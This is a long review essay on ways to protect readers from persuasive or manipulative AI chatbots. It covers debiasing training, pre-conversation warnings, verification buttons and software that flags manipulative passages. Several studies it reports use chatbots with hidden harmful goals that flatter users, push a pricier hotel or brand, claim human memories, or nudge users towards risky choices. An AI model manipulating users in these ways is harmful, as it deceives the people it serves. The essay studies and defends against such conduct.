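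The counting format may be easier to remember than the formula. In Ruscio's *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, 113 students learned to solve a problem about mammograms, some with the formula, Bayes's theorem, and others with tables, grids or tree diagrams of frequencies. All the groups did equally well on new problems straight after the lesson, but four weeks later the formula group solved fewer. The skill also carries over to harder problems of the same kind. Medical students who had learned it on a single test with two possible results later got 40% of problems right when the test had three possible results, and 81% when there were two tests.

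Such problems usually supply every number the solver needs, but a persuader may not. Suppose a chatbot argues that a common antidepressant makes people violent, and correctly says that 20% of the people who committed a violent attack in one region last year were taking it. A reader who has learned to turn percentages into numbers of people might imagine that the region has a million adults. If 50 of them committed an attack, 10 were taking the drug and 40 were not. She then needs the number of adults who take the drug, which the chatbot hasn't given.

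If 200,000 adults take the drug, the rate of attackers is 1 in 20,000 both among those who take it and among those who don't, so the figure is no evidence against the drug. If only 50,000 take it, the rate is 1 in 5,000 among those who take it and 1 in 23,750 among those who don't, and the drug deserves a closer look. The training doesn't tell her how many adults take the drug, but it makes the missing number hard to overlook, because she can't finish the calculation without it.

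### Games and videos with feedback

The two methods described so far each deal with one kind of mistake. Morewedge and colleagues tested broader training, funded by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency that wanted to reduce six biases in intelligence analysis. They ran two experiments, each covering three of the biases, and in both they randomly assigned people to watch a video for about 30 minutes or play a computer game for about an hour. In all, 481 people completed the training.

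Both formats explained the biases and suggested ways to avoid them, such as looking for contrary evidence. The games also made players commit the biases. In one, the player searches for a missing neighbour and must make decisions on limited evidence. After each level, experts explain the biases, the player learns how biased his decisions were, and he practises on new problems.

One of these problems concerns a baker whose cake turned out well although she had used honey, margarine and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients. She wants to find out whether the honey was responsible. The game teaches players to replace the honey with sugar and keep everything else the same, although it is tempting to bake another cake with honey.

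The table shows how far each bias fell from its level before training. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The later test came after 8 weeks for the first three biases and after 12 weeks for the others.

| Bias | What it means | Game, same day | Game, later | Video, same day | Video, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | Thinking oneself less biased than other people | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
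| Fundamental attribution error | Blaming someone's character for what their situation explains | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | Seeking and reading evidence so that it supports one's own idea | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | Staying too close to the first figure one sees | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Social projection | Assuming that other people think and feel as one does | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
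| Representativeness | Judging how likely something is by how typical it looks | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

The games cut bias scores by 46% and 32% on the day, and by 35% and 24% at the later test. The videos cut them by 19% and 26% on the day, and by 20% and 19% later. The effect sizes are not comparable with those for the inoculation videos, though they are much larger. Morewedge and colleagues appear to have divided the average change by how much the change varied from person to person, which can give a much larger number than dividing by the spread of the scores.

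Everyone in these experiments received some training, so the results can't show how much people would have improved just by taking a similar test twice. Morewedge and colleagues used different questions each time, so participants could not rely on remembering their answers, but they may still have learned what the researchers were looking for. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. The game usually did better.

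The results on confirmation bias raise the same doubt. The test covered six kinds of problem, but the game had taught only three. On the day, people improved about equally on the kinds they had practised (0.78) and the kinds they had not (0.79). Eight weeks later, they had lost most of the gain on the practised kinds (0.24) but kept most of it on the others (0.65). The researchers take this as evidence that the lesson generalises. It may well, but people who had merely become used to such tests would also have improved on problems they had not been taught.

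The video taught people to recognise biases better than the game did, but the game did more to reduce biased answers. In the first experiment, participants took a separate test of whether they could recognise the biases and tell them apart, scored from 0 to 100. Straight after training, those who watched the video scored 69 and those who played the game scored 59. The second experiment had a similar result. A quiz on the names of biases may therefore be a poor measure of whether a course has helped people avoid them.

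### A test that nobody announced

The usual complaint about such training is that people apply it only when something reminds them to. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, tested this on graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school. The school offered students the game about the missing neighbour as free training in managerial decisions. The students also had to solve a business case on their own in one of their ordinary courses, with a different teacher, and nobody told them that the game and the case were connected.

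In the case, the student runs a motor racing team and has to decide whether to race. Racing offers attractive rewards but risks an expensive engine failure, and withdrawing has a definite cost. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines have failed, with no apparent pattern. Another shows the temperatures of races without a failure. Only a student who compares the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail at that day's low temperature. The researchers based the case on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

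Most students wrongly chose to race even after playing the training game. The share was 58.8% among the 182 who had already played and 72.2% among the 108 who had not. The manuscript describes trained students as 29% less likely to make the wrong choice, but these shares give 19%, the figure in the abstract of the published version, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*.

Students picked a training session from a schedule instead of being assigned to groups at random, and those whose session came before the case counted as trained. Keener students may have signed up for earlier sessions, and the trained group did score slightly higher on a cognitive reflection test, though the game itself might have caused that. Sellier and colleagues found that the difference remained after they allowed for these scores and for grades. It also remained among students who had trained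 within a day of the case, before or after it: 50% of the trained students raced, compared with 86% of the untrained ones. That comparison is more even but very small, with only 14 untrained students, judging by the percentages.

It is less certain how long the benefit lasted. Of the 57 students who had trained more than six weeks earlier, 63.2% raced. That was not significantly worse than the 56.8% among those who had trained within 11 days, but with so few students, it was not clearly better than no training either.

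Another possible explanation is that the training only made students more timid, which would have produced the same result because withdrawing was both the cautious choice and the correct one. Trained students were less confident in their decisions. Sellier and colleagues found that the training still made a difference after they controlled for confidence, but the effect was barely significant (p = 0.047), and confidence is an imperfect measure of caution. A second case in which racing was the right decision would have shown which explanation was correct. Studies that show people only false headlines have the same problem.

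In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07. They gave slightly more arguments against it (1.23 compared with 1.08), but that difference could easily be chance. The training seems to have made students less inclined to come up with arguments for an attractive idea, without clearly making them better at finding objections to it. However, they may have thought of these reasons after deciding.

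### The case against training

Sellier and colleagues' result contrasts with a long record of training that failed to transfer. Morewedge and colleagues give several examples. Weather forecasters judge the chance of rain very well but are overconfident about general knowledge. Philosophers who have studied logic are as inconsistent as other academics when they judge similar moral dilemmas. Describing a treatment by its death rate instead of its survival rate changes doctors' preferences, as it does patients'. People often fail to see that a new problem has the same structure as one they have practised.

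Some training has carried over to new problems. University courses in statistics make people more likely to use statistical reasoning on everyday problems, and the Paris students applied a lesson from a detective game to a racing team. But the Paris study was a single field experiment, as PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* points out. The students also had a definite problem to solve and had to write down their reasons, which is more of a prompt to think than a reader gets from a chatbot or a news feed. When Wang and colleagues tested inoculation in an imitation feed, lessons about manipulation made little difference when people were just scrolling.

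Another objection is that people see bias in others more readily than in themselves, so someone who has learned about confirmation bias may use the idea mainly to dismiss people they disagree with. Training does seem to reduce this blind spot. In Paris, trained students scored about half a standard deviation lower on a measure of it than untrained ones. But it is much easier to agree on a questionnaire that one is as biased as anyone else than to notice the bias while it is happening. Considering the opposite may be more useful here because people don't have to admit to being biased and only have to ask themselves what they would have said if the result had been different.

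Readers also don't have time to check every claim in a chatbot's long reply carefully. Doing so wouldn't be sensible anyway, because most mental shortcuts work well most of the time. Sellier and colleagues respond to the worry that training spoils useful shortcuts by noting that their students decided better, but this shows only that the training helped on a problem designed to defeat the shortcut.

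A better answer is to keep the checks short and save them for decisions that matter. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff describe a study in which owners of very small businesses learned either standard accounting or simple rules, such as keeping business and household money in separate drawers. The simple rules improved the owners' finances more than the accounting lessons did. Readers might likewise get more from one question they remember to ask, such as "out of how many?", than from a course in probability, but this is only an analogy.

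### Which biases have a remedy

None of these experiments used persuasive text written by a language model, so matching their methods to AI-written arguments takes some guesswork. The table lists the closest method for each of the eight biases that Jaidka and Ahmed looked for in the Reddit comments.

| Bias | Closest method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Availability heuristic | Asking how many cases there are, and out of how many people | Not tested directly |
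| Representativeness heuristic | Game or video | Large reduction after 12 weeks, but no untrained group |
| Attribute substitution | None | None |
| Illusion of validity | Considering the opposite | Trained students were less sure of their own answers, but nobody tested how they judged an overconfident writer |
| Confirmation bias | Considering the opposite, or the game | Several experiments, including the business case |
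| Law of small numbers | Game, which taught that large samples are more reliable | No separate result |
| Affect heuristic | None | None |
| Base-rate neglect | Turning percentages into people | Benefit lasted 15 weeks |

The remedies are a poor match for the biases that Jaidka and Ahmed found most often. The most durable remedy is for base-rate neglect, which they rarely found, partly because of their strict labelling rule. The availability heuristic and attribute substitution were among their three most common labels, and none of these methods is a tested remedy for either. For attribute substitution, a reader could at least write down the original question and check whether the comment answers it.

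Even the training against confirmation bias only partly fits persuasive texts, because it deals with people who search for evidence to support their own ideas, and in a persuasive text the writer has already done the searching. Considering the opposite would help a reader of the food supplement article only if it prompted her to look for other studies. The Paris students had an easier task because the graph that contradicted their first impression was in the same set of papers.

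Counting people could also help readers judge vivid cases, such as the story of one kidnapping, by prompting them to ask how many children walk to school safely every day. But a chatbot allowed to lie can make up that number as easily as the story.

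## Warning readers about AI persuasion

The games that Morewedge and colleagues tested took about an hour, and hardly anyone would play one before asking a chatbot about housing policy. A warning takes a few seconds to read and can appear just before the conversation. But people may ignore it, or it may protect them only by making them distrust everything the chatbot writes.

### Four sentences before a conversation

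*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

The four-sentence warning told participants that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. It added that models make honest mistakes but can also have motives other than informing people, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

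Participants rated their views from 0 to 100, exchanged at least three messages with a model that argued against those views, and then rated them again. For people who started near the middle, the researchers chose the model's side at random. In the first study, 1,992 people discussed denser housing with GPT-4.1. The outcome combined four ratings with a choice of which of two non-profits should receive a $100 donation. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of fifteen political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. Some of them also learned which side the model would argue for.

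The table shows how much less people moved towards the model's side if they had read a warning.

| | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, general warning | −1.81 | −2.89 to −0.74 |
| Second study, general warning | −3.23 | −6.51 to 0.04 |
| Second study, general warning plus the model's side | −3.50 | −6.93 to −0.06 |

The second interval just includes zero, so that result isn't quite significant on its own. Pooling both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%).

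The paper also gives a pooled effect of −2.06 points and an average shift of 8.42 points without a warning. These two averages weight the studies and topics differently, so dividing one by the other, which gives 24%, doesn't contradict the headline figure. Suppose a warning reduced the shift from 4 points to 2 in a large study and from 12 to 6 in a small one, a 50% reduction in both. If the average effect in points mostly reflects the large study, it will be close to 2, while a simple average of the two original shifts is 8. Dividing 2 by 8 would give 25%, which is wrong for both studies.

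Some of the shift was probably drift in people's answers rather than persuasion. A person who answers 85 may answer 80 a few minutes later without having changed her mind, and because the model's arguments nearly always opposed people's first answers, that drift would count as movement toward the model's position. The drift should affect both groups equally, so the comparison between them is still fair. Since the warning could not have prevented the drift, it may have prevented more than half of the real persuasion.

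A more serious worry is that participants who had just read about manipulative chatbots may have repeated their first answers to avoid looking gullible. The donation is harder to explain this way, but the paper reports it only as part of the combined score. Participants also gave their second ratings right after the conversation, so it is unclear whether the warning would still help them the next day.

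Telling people which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference, which is unsurprising because readers can usually tell from a chatbot's first reply. However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit.

### Arguing back

Inoculation also begins with a warning, but psychologists call a warning on its own "forewarning". Orchinik and Rand based their warning on Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's 1994 persuasion knowledge model. According to the model, people resist a message once they recognise that its source is trying to persuade them.

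Readers who have been warned could resist by discounting whatever the source says, as many people do with a car salesman, or by looking for objections. Discounting weakens good and bad arguments alike, whereas looking for objections should weaken bad arguments more, because they are easier to answer. This requires the reader to know enough to answer them.

People seem less inclined to object when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial opinion. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less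 and changed their minds more.

In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many thought it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. There is little point in arguing if you can't change the other side's mind. Arguing also reminds people of their own reasons, though, so those who don't argue may hear only the chatbot's. However, people may not have cared much about the topic, which was when to exercise, and they might defend a political or religious belief against anyone, including an AI.

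If Tomaino is right, a warning could help by giving people a reason to object. Orchinik and Rand do not report whether their participants argued more. Another experiment provides some evidence, but its chatbot was telling the truth.

### A warning that protected misconceptions

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six common misconceptions about economics, such as that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one less for a citizen, or that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 tried to persuade each person of the view that most academic economists hold. Its instructions were to be as persuasive as possible but to stay truthful and not invent evidence.

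Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants read nothing. Another quarter read a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools rather than the final word. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. For half of these, the message also described the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and showed him with Nancy Pelosi (for Republicans) or Donald Trump (for Democrats).

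On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no message and by 0.86 among those who saw the message about Altman. The message about Altman thus reduced persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%), and the shorter partisan message reduced it by 23%. Of the people who saw no message, 34.4% abandoned their misconception completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the one about Altman.

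A language model then compared the transcripts in pairs. People who had seen the message about Altman wrote more and argued more, but were not clearly more dismissive. This left them further from the better-supported view, even though it seems to be what a defence against persuasion should achieve. DiGiuseppe and Robison think the message gave people a political reason to defend what they already believed, and people with such a reason can object to good arguments as well as bad ones.

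The message used only accurate facts and genuine photographs, but it encouraged a mistake in reasoning. A donation to a politician has no bearing on whether rent control produces more affordable housing, and rejecting an argument because of a donation comes close to the ad hominem fallacy. A reader who can't check a chatbot's claims may sensibly consider who built it and why, but a photograph of its maker beside a politician is very weak evidence, and here it was misleading.

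People who saw the message about Altman also trusted AI chatbots slightly less afterwards (by 0.10 standard deviations) and were less willing to have one challenge their opinions again (by 0.20). Both effects could make chatbots less useful for correcting false beliefs. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes a chatbot that corrected false beliefs about the 2024 attempt on Trump's life within days, before much evidence against the rumours had been published. A campaign that wanted to protect such rumours would only need to tell its supporters that the chatbot favoured the other side.

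### When the chatbot is right

Neither study shows that warnings improve discernment, because neither had the model argue for true claims with some people and false ones with others. Orchinik and Rand chose political questions on which both sides have reasonable arguments, so participants who changed their view less had not necessarily judged better. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested only arguments for the expert view.

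Orchinik and Rand acknowledge the problem but are somewhat reassured that their warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI in general. Trust fell by 0.83 points out of 100, and the 95% interval rules out a drop of more than about 2.4. However, people can still trust AI in general while discounting everything that one chatbot tells them in one conversation, including the parts that are true.

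In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, Claude raised scores from about 70% to 82% when it argued for the right answer and lowered them to 55% when it argued for the wrong one. If a warning halved Claude's influence in both directions, the scores would be about 76% and 63%. The warning would then raise the average score by less than one point if Claude argued for the right answer half the time, but lower it by nearly three points if Claude did so three-quarters of the time. On these figures, a warning that weakens all persuasion equally does more harm than good once the model argues for the right answer in more than about 55% of conversations.

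A warning could still be useful if it reduced the effect of bad arguments more than that of good ones, and adding one to a quiz of this kind would show whether it does. Orchinik and Rand's warning has some promise because it mentions selective evidence, which readers can't detect from the text itself. It gives them a reason to ask what the chatbot has left out, but nobody has shown that they do.

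General talk about AI can also affect how people judge things that AI did not write. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) found in *Echoes of Doubt* that information about generative AI made people believe the news less.

People will probably stop reading a warning that appears above every conversation, so chatbots could show one only when someone has instructed the model to persuade. Every conversation in Orchinik and Rand's experiments involved such an instruction, but presumably few conversations about recipes or tax forms do. However, a targeted warning depends on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot, and the operators of the covert accounts on r/ChangeMyView would not have posted one.

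### Saying only that it is an AI

A simpler rule would be to tell people when they are talking to an AI or reading something an AI wrote. This would protect them from an AI that poses as a trauma counsellor or a survivor of abuse, but they still wouldn't know whether it had been instructed to change their minds.

Telling readers that AI wrote a text may even put them at ease. In Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *AI expert shares how to build a sharper mind* (2026), Shyam Sundar, who studies the psychology of media at Penn State University, describes a "machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are objective, accurate and unbiased. This assumption is reasonable for a pocket calculator, but not for a language model that someone has told to sell a particular fund. The Debrief, a science news site, reports on a study in which a label disclosing AI authorship seems to have made false information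 more credible, possibly because of this heuristic.

Other research suggests that labels make little difference. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reliably reduce their influence. According to ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, conversations with a model reduced false beliefs whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. *Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026) found that people notice whether a source is human or AI but do not systematically judge it differently. These results are hard to reconcile with Tomaino's finding that people are more easily persuaded by something they take for an AI. The topics discussed may explain the difference, since someone who firmly believes in a conspiracy has more to say in its defence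 than someone who likes to exercise in the morning. None of these studies suggests that a label gives much protection.

The warning experiments support the same conclusion. All the participants in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study knew they would talk to ChatGPT, and more than a third of those who read no message still gave up their misconception completely. So the partisan messages had an effect beyond that of knowing the chat partner was an AI.

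How the warning describes the problem may matter too. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice about bias had no detectable effect, and their estimates make a reduction of more than about 17% unlikely. Orchinik and Rand's general warning reduced the change in people's views by 45.9%. The notice described a flaw the makers were trying to fix, while the warning said that a model might be trying to manipulate people. This fits the idea that people resist when they recognise an intention to persuade. But the two studies used different topics and opinion measures, and a fair comparison would test both texts in one experiment. The partisan messages also worked without suggesting that the bias was deliberate, so people may be wary of a hostile source as well as a hidden purpose.

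### Playing the part of a language model

Fan and colleagues built LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes, to help people understand how a language model comes to write persuasively. Players take the role of a model in training. First, they predict the next word in a text, as a model does in its initial training. Then they learn to answer questions by imitating sample answers. Finally, they see pairs of acceptable answers and choose the one that a scoring system rates higher. A wrong choice worsens the score on the screen. During the tutorial, players also write a persuasive message about losing weight and see how models use emotional appeals.

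In the experiment, 274 Americans either played LLMimic or watched a video about the history of AI. Each then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without any good cause, or helped them book a hotel while promoting one option. Participants knew the payments were imaginary.

LLMimic reduced the chatbot's odds of success by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, 95% interval 0.35 to 0.96). The request for money without a cause persuaded 32.4% of those who had watched the video. If the same odds ratio applied to that request, LLMimic would have reduced this share to about 22%. The 42% reduction is only just significant (p = 0.045), so the true effect could be much smaller.

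Success rates fell for the charity as well as for the swindler. Fan and colleagues accept that the tutorial seems to make people more resistant to persuasion in general, whether legitimate or manipulative, but they also report some signs of better judgement. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had played LLMimic gave more to the charity ($71.81 compared with $62.54) and less to the swindler ($43.18 compared with $60.82). These averages come from very few people, because each group had about 45 members and most refused the swindler.

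The other sign is doubtful. People who had played LLMimic rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than those who had not. Fan and colleagues interpret this as recognition that the chatbot was ethical. But by their own count, its most common persuasive technique was presenting information in a biased way, followed by claiming scarcity. Someone who had learned to recognise AI persuasion might be expected to trust it less.

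It is also unclear which part of the tutorial worked. Players said they understood AI better, but neither this nor their trust in AI explained who resisted. LLMimic included examples of manipulation, so it may have worked partly as a long warning. Comparing players with people who watched the history video is a poor way to test this. If the four sentences used by Orchinik and Rand worked equally well, readers would have little reason to spend 15 minutes on the tutorial.

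### A button for checking claims

Warnings and tutorials leave people to judge a chatbot's claims for themselves. *Chat but Verify*, a paper by Liao and Sundar accepted for publication in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, tested a way to help people check them. In the study, 477 people used an AI health assistant that gave false information. According to Digital Trends, it claimed that ginger could work better than chemotherapy against cancer.

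Some participants had no way to check the claims. Some only saw a verification button, some had to use it, and others could choose whether to use it. Seeing the button had almost no effect, according to Digital Trends, but people who used it found the information less credible. Exactly half of those who had a choice used it.

Comparing people who chose to check with those who didn't would exaggerate the benefit, since the people who checked may have been suspicious already. The researchers guarded against this by randomly assigning some people to a group that had to use the button. Outside an experiment, using the button is optional, and the people who skip it may be the ones who trust the chatbot most.

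The assistant's manner also mattered. The half of participants who used a chatty version trusted it more than the half who used a more mechanical one. Liao and Sundar attribute this to conversation suppressing a second assumption about machines, that they are rigid and incapable of judgement. In an earlier conference abstract, they gave a different explanation, that a conversational style makes people feel they are dealing with someone. Under either explanation, a chatbot's friendliness seems to weaken the doubts that might lead a person to check what it says.

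Unlike a warning, checking can in principle raise belief in true claims as well as lower belief in false ones. Liao and Sundar's experiment could not test this, because the assistant gave people misinformation. Checking is also safer than arguing with the chatbot. An article from MIT Sloan, a business school, describes a study of consultants who challenged a model's answer to a business problem. The model defended its first answer more strongly as they pushed harder. The article advises checking a model's answers outside the chat.

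Checking each claim would not expose selective evidence like that in the article on the food supplement. A button could help if it also searched for studies that reached the opposite conclusion. But the company that runs the chatbot would normally have to provide the button, and a company that had told its chatbot to sell the supplement would have little reason to do so.

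## Software that flags manipulative passages

A button for checking claims helps only readers who already have doubts. Software that automatically flagged manipulative passages could point out ones they had missed, if it could detect them. Researchers also rely on this kind of detection. They used language models to label the biases in the Reddit comments and to count the manipulative cues in Gemini's conversations.

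### Nine triggers in fifty articles

Fettach and De Bie tested it with BAIT, a collection of news articles with marked bias triggers. Two trained annotators, one with a master's degree in psychology and the other a linguistics student, labeled 50 articles on Covid, climate change, migration and the war in Ukraine. One of the researchers then reviewed their labels and settled the reference set of 592 passages. These make up 398 triggers, because some triggers consist of several passages, such as a claim and its later repetitions.

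| Trigger | What the passage does | Articles, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Illusory truth | Repeats a claim, so that it seems truer without further evidence | 45 |
| Negativity bias | Gives bad news more weight than comparable good news | 23 |
| Authority bias | Offers someone's standing in place of evidence | 19 |
| Illusory correlation | Links two events without good grounds | 16 |
| Stereotyping | Treats members of a group as sharing fixed traits | 14 |
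| Hindsight bias | Presents an outcome as having been obvious beforehand | 11 |
| Bandwagon effect | Uses a claim's popularity to press it on the reader | 7 |
| Identifiable victim effect | Uses one person's story in place of figures for everyone affected | 7 |
| Declinism | Compares the present with a past whose problems it leaves out | 6 |

Suppose an article says that a leading nutrition expert considers a new baby formula "potentially devastating", and gives no evidence for this anywhere. The article uses her reputation in place of evidence, so the quotation is a trigger. A second article quotes the same warning but adds that she led a study of 4,200 people, which found 12% more harmful outcomes with the new ingredient. In this article the quotation isn't a trigger, because it sums up evidence that a reader can look up and question. Software that looked only at the quotation could not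 tell the two articles apart.

Illusory truth is a less convincing category. News articles commonly repeat their main point in the headline, in the opening and near the end. A trigger that appears in nine out of ten articles does little to distinguish manipulative ones from the rest.

### What the models found

Fettach and De Bie gave the articles to six recent language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and xAI's Grok 4.5. The models' first task was to identify which triggers each article contained. Given ten labelled articles as examples, they achieved F1 scores of 0.64 to 0.69, not far below the 0.75 between the two annotators.

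This is less impressive than it sounds because some triggers are very common. A program that ignored the text and named the four most common triggers for every article would get 103 labels right, raise 97 false alarms and miss 45 triggers, for an F1 of 0.59. When given no examples, the models scored between 0.45 and 0.62, so most did about as well as that program.

The models did much worse when they had to mark the passages responsible. The best F1 for locating triggers was 0.22, from Grok 4.5, compared with 0.50 between the two annotators. The gap was about as large even on a more lenient measure that gives credit for every correctly marked character, with the best model scoring 0.28 and the annotators 0.57.

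The models also over-reported triggers with obvious surface signs. With ten examples, they reported negativity bias in an average of 39 articles, compared with 23 in the reference set. They reported authority bias in 30 articles instead of 19, and declinism in 10.5 instead of 6. Only 9% of the passages they marked for these three triggers matched the reference set, and 61% were in text that no annotator had marked for any trigger. In that text, 59% of the passages the models marked for negativity bias contained a negative word, compared with 20% of randomly chosen passages of the same length.

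One article without any triggers cited a public health agency for a fact and reported a death toll. All six models flagged the citation as authority bias and the death toll as negativity bias. A reader who trusted those flags would have started to doubt an accurate report.

Fifty articles is a small sample, and the rarest triggers appeared in only six or seven of them. The annotators agreed moderately on whether an article contained a trigger, with an average kappa of 0.53. One found negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in 11, so how many articles contain it is debatable, but even the higher count is far below 39.

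The models may also be capable of higher scores, because they received only a one-line definition of each trigger, while the annotators worked from the full codebook. Fettach and De Bie also did not turn on the models' reasoning modes. The low scores show how the models perform with a simple prompt, and developers should not assume that such a prompt is enough for a reliable detector.

Even a correct flag does not show that a passage misleads anyone. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants trusted paragraphs with appeals to urgency, authority or popularity no more than paragraphs without them (averages of 3.90 and 3.97). The participants were highly educated and may have recognised the appeals as sales talk. Fettach and De Bie marked passages as likely to bias a typical reader, but did not measure the effect on actual readers.

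### When most flags are wrong

Software has the same problem as human readers: when manipulation is rare, most of its flags can be false. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 passages are manipulative, and that a detector catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the rest. It raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 30% of its flags are right:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 50}{0.8 \times 50 + 0.1 \times 950} = \frac{40}{135} \approx 0.30$$

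If 500 of the passages were manipulative, the same detector would correctly flag 400 of them and wrongly flag 50 sound passages, so 89% of its flags would be right. A developer who tests software on a collection full of manipulative text will therefore overestimate how well it works on ordinary text. For four out of five flags to be right in the first case, the detector would have to flag only about 1% of the sound passages while still catching 80% of the manipulative ones.

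### Flags from the chatbot's own plan

The most impressive result from an interface of this kind comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), which avoided the problem of detection. In the study, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a hidden and harmful goal, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

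About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in a chatbot's replies. After the third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative and identified the pressure in that reply as emotional, cognitive or social. From then on, a small tag appeared under every reply that used a tactic. Clicking on the reply highlighted the phrase, named the tactic, such as flattery or false scarcity, and explained how it might work on the reader and what hidden aim it might serve. A summary styled like a nutrition label showed the share of replies that used a tactic.

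After seven to ten messages, people in the ordinary chat had moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. Those with DISARM had moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval about 8 to 16 points). People with DISARM also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0) and were less inclined to act on its advice (3.2, compared with 4.2).

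However, DISARM did not have to detect anything, because the chatbot chose its tactic before writing each reply and the interface displayed that choice. Smith and colleagues designed it this way to test how useful accurate flags are, separately from how hard they are to produce. They had also tried using a language model to identify the tactics from the text alone. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies, they agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.35 to 0.49), and the model's labels barely agreed with either researcher's (0.01 to 0.11). The 78% therefore shows what nearly perfect flags might achieve, and nobody yet knows how to produce such flags for a chatbot whose plan is secret.

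It is also unclear how much the flags themselves contributed, because Smith and colleagues tested the opening notice, tags, explanations and summary only as a package. The notice was itself a warning about manipulation, and Orchinik and Rand's four sentences roughly halved persuasion without marking any passages. A group that saw only the notice would have shown whether the other features added to its effect.

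### A dog that barks

In *AI Watchdog* (August 2026), Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues used a real detector and varied when the warning appeared. Their interface shows an animated dog beside the chat. A separate language model, Llama 3.3, checks each reply for manipulative tactics. When it detects one, the dog barks and a message appears with the name of the suspected tactic and a prompt to reflect.

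The 150 participants, all Americans, used a chatbot built on GPT-4o to plan a week in Paris and then research a work presentation on social media. In ten of its 28 replies, the chatbot followed instructions to flatter the user, favour one brand, claim human memories, raise a topic nobody had asked about, or encourage something harmful. After each of these replies, the participant decided whether to go along with the chatbot's suggestion. Participants could also flag any message they found manipulative.

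| Group (30 people each) | Followed the chatbot's suggestion | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning during the chat, easy to dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning during the chat, written reply required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Of the four interventions, only the warning that people could dismiss led them to accept significantly fewer suggestions than no intervention did. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that timely warnings with little friction are the most promising. But the four interventions did not differ significantly from one another, and the briefings narrowly missed a significant difference from no intervention. With 30 people in each group, the experiment gives some evidence that a warning during the chat helps, but almost none that it works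 better than a briefing beforehand.

Following fewer suggestions is not always an improvement. In one scripted reply, the chatbot complimented the user's taste and then made a suggestion that could have been good even if the compliment was hollow. The choice between two real hotels is a better measure, because the chatbot praised the one with the higher price and the lower Google rating. Half the people without an intervention chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who could dismiss the warning. This was a single decision by 60 people, but it is the clearest case in either experiment of a flag leading to a better choice.

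The detector raised many false alarms. In the group with the dismissible warning, it caught an average of 8.7 of the ten scripted tactics but also flagged 4.1 of the 18 neutral replies. A few of those flagged replies may have contained real manipulation, but people who checked a sample of neutral replies found it in only about 2%. About 68% of the alarms were therefore correct, in a conversation where more than a third of the replies were manipulative by design. If only 5% of replies were manipulative and the detector had the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 17% of its alarms would be correct.

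### Harmless conversations

Neither experiment shows how such software affects readers' responses to honest advice. Every chatbot in the DISARM study had a harmful goal, so a participant who rejected everything it said would have counted as fully protected. Smith and colleagues did measure general trust in AI assistants, which fell in both groups after participants learned about the manipulation. Belief that assistants have their users' interests at heart fell significantly further among those who had used DISARM.

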